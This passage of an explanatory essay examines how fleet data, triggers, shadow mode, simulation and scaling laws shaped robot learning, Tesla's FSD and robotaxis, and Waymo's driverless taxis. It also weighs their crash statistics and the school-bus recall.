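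Generalist, by contrast, paid people for varied data from the start. Its half a million hours amount to 57 years, well beyond the single year in Goldberg's estimate, but he counted recordings of robots and most of Generalist's show people. At 10,000 hours a week, the company would need about 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data. If its collection doubled every year, it would need about eleven.

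Robots probably don't need that much data, though. The estimate describes how much data went into chatbots, not how much a robot needs for a given job. Fifty-seven years of recordings were enough for GEN-1 to reach 99% on a few tasks, if the company's tests are sound, and Robin's model did better than the hand-written rules after training on 395,000 picks. But GEN-1.5 reached only 59% on short, simple tasks, so it is still far from being able to do any job on request. The 2026 results weaken the claim that progress must wait for a data set as large as a chatbot's, but they fit Goldberg's view that general-purpose robots will take longer than the optimists expect.

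### What the recordings leave out

Rodney Brooks, whose company Rethink Robotics made the Baxter robot that Pinto and Gupta used, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that more recordings of the same kind would not be enough. He criticizes companies such as Tesla and Figure for training humanoid robots on videos of people's hands, which contain no record of touch or of the forces at the wrist. Remote control usually captures little of either, and the operator can't feel much through it. A human hand has 17,000 sensors for light touch, according to Fortune (2025).

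Supporters of the data approach point to speech recognition and language models, which improved greatly once engineers stopped programming the details and let the systems learn from examples. Brooks replies that engineers still prepared the input carefully. Speech software, for instance, first splits sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering that preserve what a listener needs to understand the words. By the same reasoning, a system cannot learn to control force from recordings that contain no information about it.

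Generalist's grippers partly address this objection. The people wearing them can feel what they are doing, so touch guides their movements even where the recording has no touch data. The company attributes the slow, awkward movements in remote-control data to the lack of force feedback.

Robots have also done more without touch sensors than Brooks's argument suggests. The robots in Physical Intelligence's tests had only three cameras and measurements of their joint and gripper positions. They still pressed ground coffee flat and locked the filter holder into an espresso machine, with a success rate above 90% for the whole task. The 96-robot project's policy also used only images and joint positions, and it plugged in a phone charger in 97.5% of trials. Camera images often show the result of a contact, and a joint that stops short of its target can indicate resistance.

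These successes are consistent with Brooks's claim, which is about human-level dexterity. He agrees with his colleague Benjie Holson that folding towels and T-shirts needs little sense of touch. One of Holson's harder tests is to hang up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button. Physical Intelligence's robots only had to fold button-up shirts, the only task on which they stayed below 90%. A fair test of Brooks's claim would train the same robot with and without touch data on jobs like fastening buttons, which none of these projects has done.

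Forecasts still differ widely. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2025 that the problem was "a few-years-away", while Brooks expected the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, as Scientific American reports. In August 2026, the founder of the humanoid maker Unitree said robots that can do most tasks in an unfamiliar place on a simple instruction were three to ten years away, according to CzechCrunch's *Vědci opustili skvělé kariéry a plní si miliardový sen*. He blamed the delay on robots' difficulty transferring skills between tasks and making the most delicate movements.

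## Tesla's driver-assistance cars

Tesla relies largely on its customers for driving data. By late April 2026, they were driving about 29 million miles a day with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, according to Agent009's *Tesla Logs 10 Billion Miles Using Full Service Driving*. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates on highways and city streets, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

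A fleet that large records far more video than Tesla could upload, let alone train on, so what the fleet learns depends on which clips the company selects.

### How a car decides what to send

New Atlas quotes Musk as saying in 2019 that "essentially, everyone's training the network, all the time," whether Autopilot is on or off. *Layman's Explanation of Tesla AI Day*, a post on an owners' forum, calls this only partly true. A car runs the network it has downloaded and doesn't learn from its own trips. It can upload clips of about ten seconds when they match something Tesla has asked for, but driving that produces no match adds nothing to the training data.

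The software that looks for matches is called a trigger. Some triggers are simple rules, such as "the camera and the radar disagree". Others are small classifiers, which Electrek describes based on a Tesla patent application. The driving network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns a camera image into its final output. The classifier uses some of these numbers to produce a score, which the car uses to decide whether to send the recording. This needs little extra computing, because the network has already done most of the computation. codecompass00's *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* gives shopping carts and odd weather as examples of what one classifier might look for.

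Such a classifier can be useful even if most of the images it flags are false alarms. Suppose one image in 100,000 shows a shopping cart in the road, and the classifier catches nine out of ten of these but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other images. From a million images, the cars would send nine that show a cart and about 1,000 that don't. Just under 1% of the uploads would show a cart, which is almost 900 times the original share, and Tesla can sort through a thousand images.

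### Labels from hindsight

The uploaded clips then need labels for the cars, lane lines and other objects in them. People can draw these by hand, but software can often work them out from the rest of the recording. A Tesla patent, *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements*, gives the example of a lane line. Software uses the clearest images from a period such as 30 seconds to work out where the line ran, and attaches that position to a single image as its label. At 60 miles an hour, a car reaches a point 80 meters ahead in three seconds, so a line that is a few blurred pixels in one image is clear in a later one. The network in the car learns to infer the line from the blurred image.

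Tesla's servers can also run larger networks than its cars can, because the servers don't need to produce results in a fraction of a second. By August 2021 they were processing clips of 45 seconds to a minute that included video, satellite positions and motion readings, according to CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021). The clips came from both customers' cars and Tesla's engineering cars.

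According to the forum post, Tesla's network lost track of its surroundings when something like a passing snowplow covered the cameras in snow. Tesla gathered clips with almost no visibility from its fleet and automatically labeled 10,000 of them in a week, which would have taken people several months. After retraining, the network could remember where things were until the view cleared.

Poor visibility remained a problem. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into FSD after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian.

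### Predicting when another car will cut in

Tesla explained its full cycle to investors at its Autonomy Day in April 2019. The speaker was Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, and his example was a car in the next lane that is about to move in front. The forum post gives the steps:

1. Tesla sent the fleet a query. Whenever another vehicle moved into a car's lane, the car uploaded a clip of about ten seconds.
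2. The clips needed no labeling by hand, because each one showed a vehicle cutting in. The seconds before the move became examples of what a coming cut-in looks like.
3. A network trained on these clips and picked out the clues by itself, such as a blinker, a slow drift or a slight change of angle.
4. Tesla put the network into customers' cars in shadow mode, where it made predictions without controlling anything. The cars flagged cut-ins that it had missed and cut-ins that it had predicted but that never happened.
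5. The flagged clips went into the next training run, and the new network went back into shadow mode.
6. When the predictions were good enough, Tesla sent the network out in a wireless update, and the cars began to act on it.

The last step came about three months before the event, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019).

Shadow mode is unusually well suited to checking predictions of cut-ins, because the network's prediction doesn't affect whether the other car moves over. The network's own driving decisions are harder to check. If the network would have turned earlier than the driver did, shadow mode reveals the disagreement but can't show which choice was right, because the car never made the earlier turn.

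Shadow mode also does not reveal the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues analysed, because a person is driving. Automotive Testing Technology International quotes a letter in which Tesla says that shadow mode lets it compare new features safely with Autopilot and with "how drivers actually drive". Shadow mode can do this, but Tesla has to let a driving policy control the car to find out where it goes wrong over a whole trip.

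### A million clips in four months

Karpathy gave more numbers in June 2021 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Tesla had begun selling cars without radar and needed a network that could judge distance and speed from cameras alone. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that the training set contained one million ten-second clips, with six billion labeled objects, and took up 1.5 petabytes. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* (2021) reports that the cars used 221 triggers to find material. The triggers included disagreements between cameras or between camera and radar, tunnel entrances, and cars with objects on the roof.

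Tesla refined the data over seven rounds of shadow mode. In each round, engineers compared the new network's output with the older software's output, the radar readings and the driver's behavior. They turned wrong predictions into tests for later versions, added similar examples to the training set and retrained the network. The work took about 20 people four months, according to *Tesla Vision*, a set of notes on the talk. Each round took about two and a half weeks on average, while Google's waste-sorting robots got a new policy roughly every week.

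Producing six billion labels by hand, at one second per object, would have taken one person 190 years without a break. So Tesla's servers did most of the labeling, with radar as a check, and people corrected the results.

The training set contained only a small share of the fleet's driving. A million ten-second clips come to about 2,800 hours, or about 83,000 miles at 30 miles an hour. Tesla's fleet had about a million cars at the time, so together they could cover that distance by driving about 150 yards each. Amazon's Robin likewise trained on a tiny share of its fleet's picks.

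This suggests more cars would not have made the project much faster. Tesla needed a large fleet to find enough examples of tunnels and overloaded roof racks quickly, but people first had to decide to look for them. When someone at the conference asked whether software could invent the triggers, Karpathy said that would be very tricky, because general triggers would not capture the ways the network fails. According to TechTalks, developing and refining the triggers took the whole four months.

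In one example from *Tesla Vision*, the old software detected a stationary object from 110 meters away, while a car using the new network began to slow down at 180 meters. At 60 miles an hour, the extra 70 meters gives the car another 2.6 seconds.

Karpathy's crash figures are harder to interpret. The old software had one crash per five million miles, and the new one had none in its first 15 million. At the old rate, there would have been about three crashes over that distance, and the chance of having none would have been 5%. But Autopilot was switched on for 1.7 million of those miles. If the old rate refers to driving on Autopilot, as seems likely, the old software would have had a 71% chance of driving that far without a crash.

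Driving also takes more than seeing well. In 2021, FSD's test version could finish trips on quiet roads without intervention but struggled in busy traffic like San Francisco's, according to the forum thread *Karpathy talk today at CVPR 2021*.

### Version 12 and end-to-end training

Until then, neural networks identified what was around the car, and hand-written code did most of the planning. According to the forum post on AI Day, the code took 1.5 milliseconds to simulate about 2,500 ways the next few seconds might go. It then chose a rough plan and refined the path for comfort and safety. The whole process repeated 36 times a second.

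Version 12 of FSD, which reached customers widely in 2024, replaced this on city streets with a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. Engineers call this end-to-end training. According to Tesla's release notes, the network had trained on millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. In *Tesla Full Self-Driving*, Slatton (2024), a Tesla owner, called the switch the main improvement and thought human-level driving was now in sight.

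End-to-end training uses whatever the driver did as the correct answer, instead of the labels used to train the older networks, such as "stop sign, 40 meters ahead". This is imitation learning, as with Google's RT-1. It makes labeling much easier, but a network that copies every driver will also copy those who speed and roll through stop signs. Tesla therefore has to choose good drivers as well as interesting situations. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, reported in 2023 that Tesla staff graded clips by looking for what a five-star Uber driver would do, and that the network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million clips.

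Mistakes are harder to repair in an end-to-end network. If an older version of the software failed to stop for a cyclist, engineers could check whether it had missed the cyclist or planned badly. An end-to-end network may not clearly separate detecting from planning, and engineers can't fix a mistake by rewriting a rule. They have to find more examples and train the network again, without making it worse at something else.

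Imitation also brings back the problem of compounding errors. Tesla has an advantage here over a company that only records human drivers, because Tesla's customers let the software drive, which produces on-policy data. When they take over, Tesla also gets corrections, as the 96-robot project did from its operators. These corrections are messier than in a laboratory, because a driver may take over when the car is about to hit something, when it is too slow, or when the driver sees a better parking space.

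### Six billion miles, then ten billion

Musk has often tied self-driving to a mileage total or a date.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2016: worldwide approval by regulators would take about 6 billion miles | FSD had passed 7 billion supervised miles by the end of 2025, without worldwide approval |
| April 2019: robotaxis with no one in them in 2020 | Tesla began offering rides without a safety monitor in late January 2026 |
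| January 2026: safe unsupervised driving needs about 10 billion miles of data | FSD passed 10 billion by May 2026, and drivers still had to supervise it in September |

CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) reports the second forecast, and Salkunrakentaja (2026), a Finnish investment site, reports the third.

The two mileage figures measure slightly different things. In 2016 Musk was estimating how much driving regulators would require, even after the software was much better than a person. In 2026 he was estimating how much data the software needed to meet extremely rare situations. Both treat miles as a measure of progress, but miles are a fairly poor one, because a network will learn much less from another million miles of clear highway than from a thousand miles of icy side streets. According to Salkunrakentaja, more than three billion of the first eight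 billion miles were in cities, so up to five billion were on other, usually simpler roads.

There is also no reason to expect a sudden change at ten billion miles. If, hypothetically, FSD's failures fell with data as steeply as those of Google's grasping arms did in 2016, going from eight to ten billion miles would reduce them by about 10%.

The fleet reached the total quickly because its daily mileage had doubled from 14 million miles at the start of the year. But Agent009 noted that Tesla would not turn on unsupervised driving immediately, and the company's next step was a new model rather than another mileage target. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) describes version 15 as a new design with roughly ten times as many parameters. Tesla evidently thought that the model's size, as well as any shortage of data, was limiting FSD.

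### The robotaxis

The robotaxi service is a much better test of whether the software can drive alone. It opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a safety monitor on board. By September 2026 it also covered Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, and Tesla had removed the monitors from most cars outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Date | Total reported | Kind of miles |
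|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2026 | About 800,000 (estimate) | Paid, nearly all with a monitor |
| July 22, 2026 | 380,000 | Driverless |
| September 3, 2026 | 1 million | Driverless |
| December 2, 2026 | 10 million | "Autonomous" |

The last figure may not be comparable to the two before it. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether it counted supervised rides or testing from before the paid service began.

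The total could be entirely driverless, but only with very fast growth. Between July and September, the cars averaged about 14,000 driverless miles a day. To reach ten million by December 2, they would have had to average 100,000 a day from then on. Tesla had spoken of double-digit weekly growth. Growth of 20% a week throughout would be just enough, while 10% would give a total of about 4.5 million. Kothari cites a crowd-sourced tracker's count of 1,300 vehicles, and for a fleet that size, 100,000 miles a day is only 77 miles per vehicle. But a mixture of driverless and supervised miles would explain the total just as well.

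Even ten million miles would be about a third of what customers drive with FSD in a day, and less than a twentieth of the more than 200 million driverless miles that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had completed by August.

### Crashes

By mid-February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, five of them from December and January. They included collisions with a bus and a heavy vehicle, impacts with fixed objects and two accidents while reversing. Tesla also revised an earlier report to add an injury that required hospital treatment. The news site Electrek calculated that this was about one crash per 57,000 miles, according to Salkunrakentaja. Tesla's safety report gives human drivers one minor collision per 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis crashed about four times as often.

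The sample has only 14 crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Even one crash per 105,000 miles is more than twice the human rate, so the small sample doesn't explain the gap.

A more serious problem is that the robotaxi and human crash rates are counted differently. The estimate of 800,000 miles covers paid rides, but robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, and they can crash then too. If a third of their miles were empty, the rate would be one crash per 86,000 miles. City streets also have more minor collisions than highways, and people don't report every scrape, whereas Tesla has to file crash reports on its robotaxis. All of this makes the robotaxis look worse than they were. On the other hand, a monitor was on board for nearly all those miles and presumably prevented some crashes. The filings therefore don't give a reliable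 ratio, but they don't support the idea that the software was safer than a person at that point.

Tesla's later claims concern driverless miles only. In July 2026 the company reported "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The claim depends heavily on what counts as "notable", and Teslarati's version covers only incidents the vehicles caused. Even if the vehicles had no collisions at all, an average driver would have a 19% chance of matching that record, based on Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles.

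### Comparisons with human drivers

Tesla makes a much stronger safety claim for customers' cars. By its figures, drivers using FSD go several times as far between collisions as the average American driver. The comparison draws on billions of miles of driving, so its weaknesses don't come from a small sample.

But the figure measures the software and an attentive driver together. Suppose the software alone would crash once every 10,000 miles, and drivers prevent 99% of those crashes. Together they would crash once every million miles, less than a quarter as often as Tesla's average for human drivers. Without the driver, the software would crash about 23 times as often as that average.

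The groups also differ in ways unrelated to FSD. The average American car is more than a decade old, and many lack automatic emergency braking. FSD users can switch the software off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, so the hardest miles may count as human driving. A fairer test would compare the same Teslas on the same kinds of road, with FSD on and off.

FSD may well make supervised driving safer, and none of this shows that it makes such driving more dangerous. But the comparison can't show whether the car would be safe with nobody watching, as the robotaxi business requires.

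### Measuring improvement between versions

Miles per intervention seems to avoid some of these problems, because it counts the times a driver had to take over from the software. Owners record their interventions in a public tracker. In 2024 AMCI, an outside testing firm, drove two releases of version 12.5 for more than 1,000 miles in Southern California and had to intervene over 75 times, or about once every 13 miles.

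The owners' averages suffer from selection bias, because drivers choose where to use FSD, and their choices change as the software improves. Imagine 1,000 miles of driving with each of two versions:

| | Highway miles | City miles | Interventions | Miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 900, one intervention per 300 | 100, one per 10 | 3 + 10 = 13 | 77 |
| New version | 500, one intervention per 500 | 500, one per 20 | 1 + 25 = 26 | 38 |

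The new version is better on both kinds of road, but its overall score is half as good because drivers now trust it in the city. Bias can also raise the score without any change to the software, if drivers learn which junctions the car handles badly and take over before reaching them without recording an intervention.

The people who log their drives are also volunteers, often enthusiasts, and a nervous driver will take over long before a relaxed one. AMCI's test avoided some of this by using its own drivers, but 75 interventions in one region are weak evidence about the rest of the country, and a single campaign can't show a trend. To compare versions properly, the same testers would have to drive the same randomly chosen routes with each version, ideally without knowing which one was running. Tesla could run such a test far more easily than anyone outside the company.

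### Does the size of the fleet pay off?

In making his case for the fleet, Karpathy told the CVPR audience that "success is guaranteed" with a large, clean and diverse data set and a large network. Tesla could request 10,000 clips of whiteouts from its cars, while a company with a few hundred test cars might wait months to collect that many. Karpathy also argued that a car that uses cameras to interpret the road can in principle drive anywhere, whereas a system that needs detailed maps works only where someone has made and maintained them.

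There is good evidence for the claim about variety. Cut-in prediction and camera-based distance estimation both improved because the fleet could supply particular examples on request. RT-1 also gained more from varied tasks than from repetition. Customers can use FSD across a whole country, which no robotaxi company with a mapped service area can offer.

Critics reply that if data were the main thing missing, Tesla's billions of miles should have produced a safe driver by now. Salkunrakentaja points out that Waymo has a fraction of Tesla's data and a better safety record. This shows that a company can reach driverless service without Tesla's mileage, but it doesn't prove that the data is useless, since Waymo also uses detailed maps, a limited area and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. One reader of TechTalks' article argued that cameras can all fail for the same reason,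 as when a car leaves a tunnel into bright sun, and that a second type of sensor guards against this. TechTalks doubted whether training on examples alone can prepare a car for situations unlike those examples.

In 2019 Musk dismissed such restrictions, telling investors, "If you need a geofenced area, you don't have real self-driving." Tesla's own driverless service didn't meet that standard in September 2026. It ran in parts of six metropolitan areas between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., and Tesla was waiting for part of version 15 before operating it overnight. Tesla's record supports only the narrower claim that a large fleet is extremely good at finding examples of a problem engineers already know about. The fleet's total mileage has been a poor guide to when the cars can drive alone.

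Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies cameras and software to many carmakers, uses customers' cars to build a shared map. Their cameras recognize lane edges, signs and the paths that drivers take, and the cars send in about 10 kilobytes of data per kilometer. Tesla's clips of 2021 averaged 1.5 gigabytes for ten seconds, roughly a million times as much for the same stretch of road at city speeds. Mobileye's map gives cars facts about places, as Tesla's averaging of drivers' paths did in 2015, while a retrained network gives them a skill.

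Sharing a fact through a map is quicker than retraining, and it doesn't require shadow mode. Once the map shows a stop line hidden behind a bend, every car that downloads it can prepare for that line. Karpathy objected that detailed maps are too expensive to keep current, though this is less of a problem when ordinary traffic updates the map. However, the map doesn't help cars with hidden stop lines that no one has driven past yet.

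## Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo took people out of the driver's seat years before Tesla did, and with far less driving to learn from. Kothari reports that Waymo's first 10 million autonomous miles took ten years and the next 10 million took one. Nearly all of those miles had a person at the wheel, ready to take over. In 2020, the year Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, its cars drove just 74,000 miles there without a driver, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). All three work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

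Waymo (2023) reported its first million driverless miles in February 2023. Later totals also come from the company, some as reported in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

| Date | Total driverless miles |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | 1 million |
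| End of 2024 | About 50 million |
| End of September 2025 | 127 million |
| End of December 2025 | 170.7 million |
| End of March 2026 | 220.6 million |
| End of June 2026 | 271.3 million |

Tesla's customers drive 271 million miles with FSD in a little over nine days. Waymo's growth flattened in 2026, with about 50 million miles in each of the first two quarters. But the latest total covers five metropolitan areas, so it appears to leave out the newest cities. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo was running a driverless service in 13 areas after launching in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on September 1, 2026.

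Waymo does not publish the exact size of its fleet, but a recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 cars. If that was the whole fleet, each car averaged about 155 miles a day that quarter.

### From recorded drives to new software

With so few cars, Waymo can record a lot from each one, but its engineers can't watch millions of miles of driving every week. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an AI model called the Critic that searches the recordings for them. It looks for unsafe moves, breaches of traffic law, and clumsy turns or braking. A typical improvement goes roughly like this:

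1. The cars record what their sensors detected and what the software did.
2. The Critic flags undesirable driving, and engineers concentrate on the hardest cases.
3. Engineers recreate a scene in simulation and vary it, for instance by making another car cut in earlier.
4. They train a new version of the software, and the Critic judges its driving in simulation.
5. Waymo checks the new version against its safety guidelines before releasing it to the cars.

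The simplest simulation replays a recorded drive, but it becomes unrealistic as soon as the new software does something different. If the new version brakes a second earlier than the taxi did in the original drive, the car behind still moves as it did in the recording and may hit the taxi, although a real driver would have slowed down. Waymo therefore uses closed-loop simulation, in which the other road users react. This avoids a limitation of Tesla's shadow mode, which can't show what would have happened if the software had been in control.

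In February 2026 the company introduced the Waymo World Model, a neural network that generates driving scenes with matching camera images and lidar readings. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive virtual worlds. Engineers can ask for scenes that no Waymo car has recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

Simulated practice is cheap and safe, but its usefulness depends on how accurate the simulation is. Google's waste-sorting robots learned to give up on chip bags because their simulator treated the bags as rigid. Similarly, a taxi could learn to drive too boldly if simulated drivers always yield. Engineers also can't use the simulator to discover which unusual scenes they have forgotten to include.

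Waymo gives its software more help than Tesla does. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar works through fog and heavy rain. A detailed map shows the permanent features of the road, so the onboard computer can concentrate on what has changed. A separate system checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block dangerous ones.

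This help probably explains part of how Waymo managed with fewer miles. In its blog post, the company also claims that its experience proves cameras alone are not enough. The crash record shows that the full combination works, but it can't show that cameras alone would be insufficient, because Waymo has not run the same service with cameras only.

### Do better predictions make a better driver?

A taxi has to anticipate what everyone around it will do. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested how this ability improves with more data and computing. The Waymo researchers used 447,000 hours of driving over 5.6 million miles. To keep the quality high, they chose only recordings in which one of the company's trained safety drivers was driving by hand. They used no data from Waymo's driverless fleet, which covers the same distance in about ten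 days.

The model receives five seconds of movement, the road layout and the traffic lights, and predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. It chooses one small movement after another from a fixed list, much as a chatbot writes text. Its error is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gave a low probability to what the road users actually did.

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. The lowest error they could reach with a given amount of computing followed the formula

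L(C) = a · C^b + L∞

where C is the amount of computing used for training, L is the error, and a, b and L∞ are constants fitted to the results. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as computing grows. L∞ is a floor that more computing would not remove. Some of it may be real uncertainty, because nobody can always predict whether a pedestrian will cross. The researchers suspect that it mostly reflects the limits of their experiment, such as too little data, overlapping examples and a simplified description of each scene.

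They also worked out how best to divide a computing budget:

best model size ∝ C^0.63  best number of training examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computing, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. At that rate, ten times as many examples would require nearly 190 times the computing. A fleet that records ten times as much data therefore gains little unless the company's computing capacity grows even faster.

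The best driving model was also about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same computing budget, so it needed far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is partly because most driving is uneventful.

Better prediction led to better driving, at least in simulation. The researchers briefly trained each model further to drive one car along a route. Ten times a second, the software drew 128 possible paths and followed one close to their average, slightly favoring those that made more progress. A 30-second test counted as a failure if the car crashed or if the distance it covered differed greatly from the human driver's. Models trained with more computing failed less often.

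This result goes beyond Generalist's scaling law for robots, which only predicts the error on recorded actions. Earlier driving studies often found that good predictions did not lead to good driving, but they compared models of quite different designs, while Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale. Their test still scores a car on how closely it resembles a human driver, so a car that sensibly drove very slowly past a school would fail. They caution that their range of computing budgets was too narrow to establish a power law for driving failures.

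The researchers also left the Waymo car out of the training data and used only the road users around it, and the model still learned to predict the Waymo car's behavior. Ten miles of observing other road users were as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations by the company's drivers. A fleet can therefore learn from the traffic it passes as well as from its own driving, though Waymo's cars made all of these recordings, and recordings from other sources might be less useful.

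### Crashes compared with human drivers

In the latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues from Waymo analyzed 56.7 million driverless miles. The biggest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions of this type than human drivers would have had over the same distance (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

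Waymo has since used the same method to analyze 271.3 million miles of driving, and it published the results on its website. The figures below are for crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
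| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Across all crash types, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction corresponds to about three crashes instead of 58. Despite the small number of crashes, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

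The comparison depends more on the human benchmark. Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because busy downtown streets have more crashes than quiet suburbs. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the estimated 32% that people don't report. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers doesn't include it.

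Teoh and colleagues did an independent check, published as a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the government, so the researchers read 736 crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

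Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where it had driven very little. Streetsblog (2026) notes that the weak result for San Francisco may come from differences in what people report. Geography probably plays a part too. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, over five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS used. Without the correction for unreported crashes, it would still be 4.56. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban region, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis work. Weighting by location makes sense, but it has a large effect on the result, and Waymo chose the weighting and benefits from it.

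Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car, and those crashes caused fewer injuries. If the empty cars had been as likely to be in an injury crash as the occupied ones, the 81% reduction in injury crashes that Teoh and colleagues found would have been roughly 74%. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't come from better driving. Empty cars can also add to traffic. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger in September 2026.

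Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, also suggest that Waymo's taxis are safer than human drivers. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared only with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

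Streetsblog also objects to the benchmark, calling the average human driver far too low a bar. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average doesn't make a car "safe", but they consider it an important baseline. The average is the relevant comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, because it describes the driving that the taxis replace. It is less useful for judging whether Waymo could reasonably have prevented a particular crash.

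### Did the taxis get safer with experience?

The crash figures show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, but they give little evidence that the cars are improving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. With 38 times as many miles, the reduction is 82%. If the crash rate had fallen with experience as steeply as the grasping failures of Google's robot arms did in 2016, it would have dropped to about a sixth of its earlier level. It dropped by about a tenth, and even that change may not be real, because Waymo refined its benchmark in the meantime.

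Teoh and colleagues found that the crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. But there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so the difference could be due to chance.

The cars may well have improved more than this suggests. Waymo kept adding streets and cities, so its software was driving in new places while the average stayed about the same. Many of the remaining crashes are also hard for a taxi to prevent, even with more training. Rear-end collisions now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in the IIHS data the Waymo car was hit from behind in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. Experience seems to have helped Waymo mainly by letting it expand without becoming less safe.

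### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus while children were getting off. Waymo's fleet had driven about 127 million driverless miles by then. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In Austin, the school district reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars from the start of the school year in August to late November.

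Waymo had updated the software in all its cars by November 17, about eight weeks after the incident in Atlanta and three months after the school year began in Austin. In December it filed a formal recall for the fault, but no car had to go to a garage because all the cars had already received the update wirelessly.

The Austin district reported more violations after the update, and by January 2026 its total had passed 20. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, but the company refused. In January the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents, opened its own inquiry.

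There are two likely reasons why so many earlier miles hadn't prevented this. Taxis encounter stopped school buses only on school days, mostly during a few hours in the morning and afternoon. City taxis also constantly have to drive around stopped delivery vans and ordinary buses, and only a school bus's lights and small stop arm show that they must wait instead.

Bus cameras and bystanders exposed the problem, which Waymo's excellent crash statistics had not revealed because passing a stopped school bus rarely causes a crash. Waymo could have searched its recordings for stopped school buses at any time, and a rule that every driver learns was an obvious thing to test. The failure seems to have come from inadequate checking more than from a shortage of data.

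Such a fault is hard to repair because feedback is slow. Austin had about one reported violation a week. At that rate, more than a third of weeks would have no violations even if the update had done nothing. Engineers would need about three weeks in a row without a violation to be reasonably confident that the update had helped. Simulation can speed up the repair, but engineers would still need to observe the cars on the road for those weeks, because the first fix presumably passed Waymo's simulations too.

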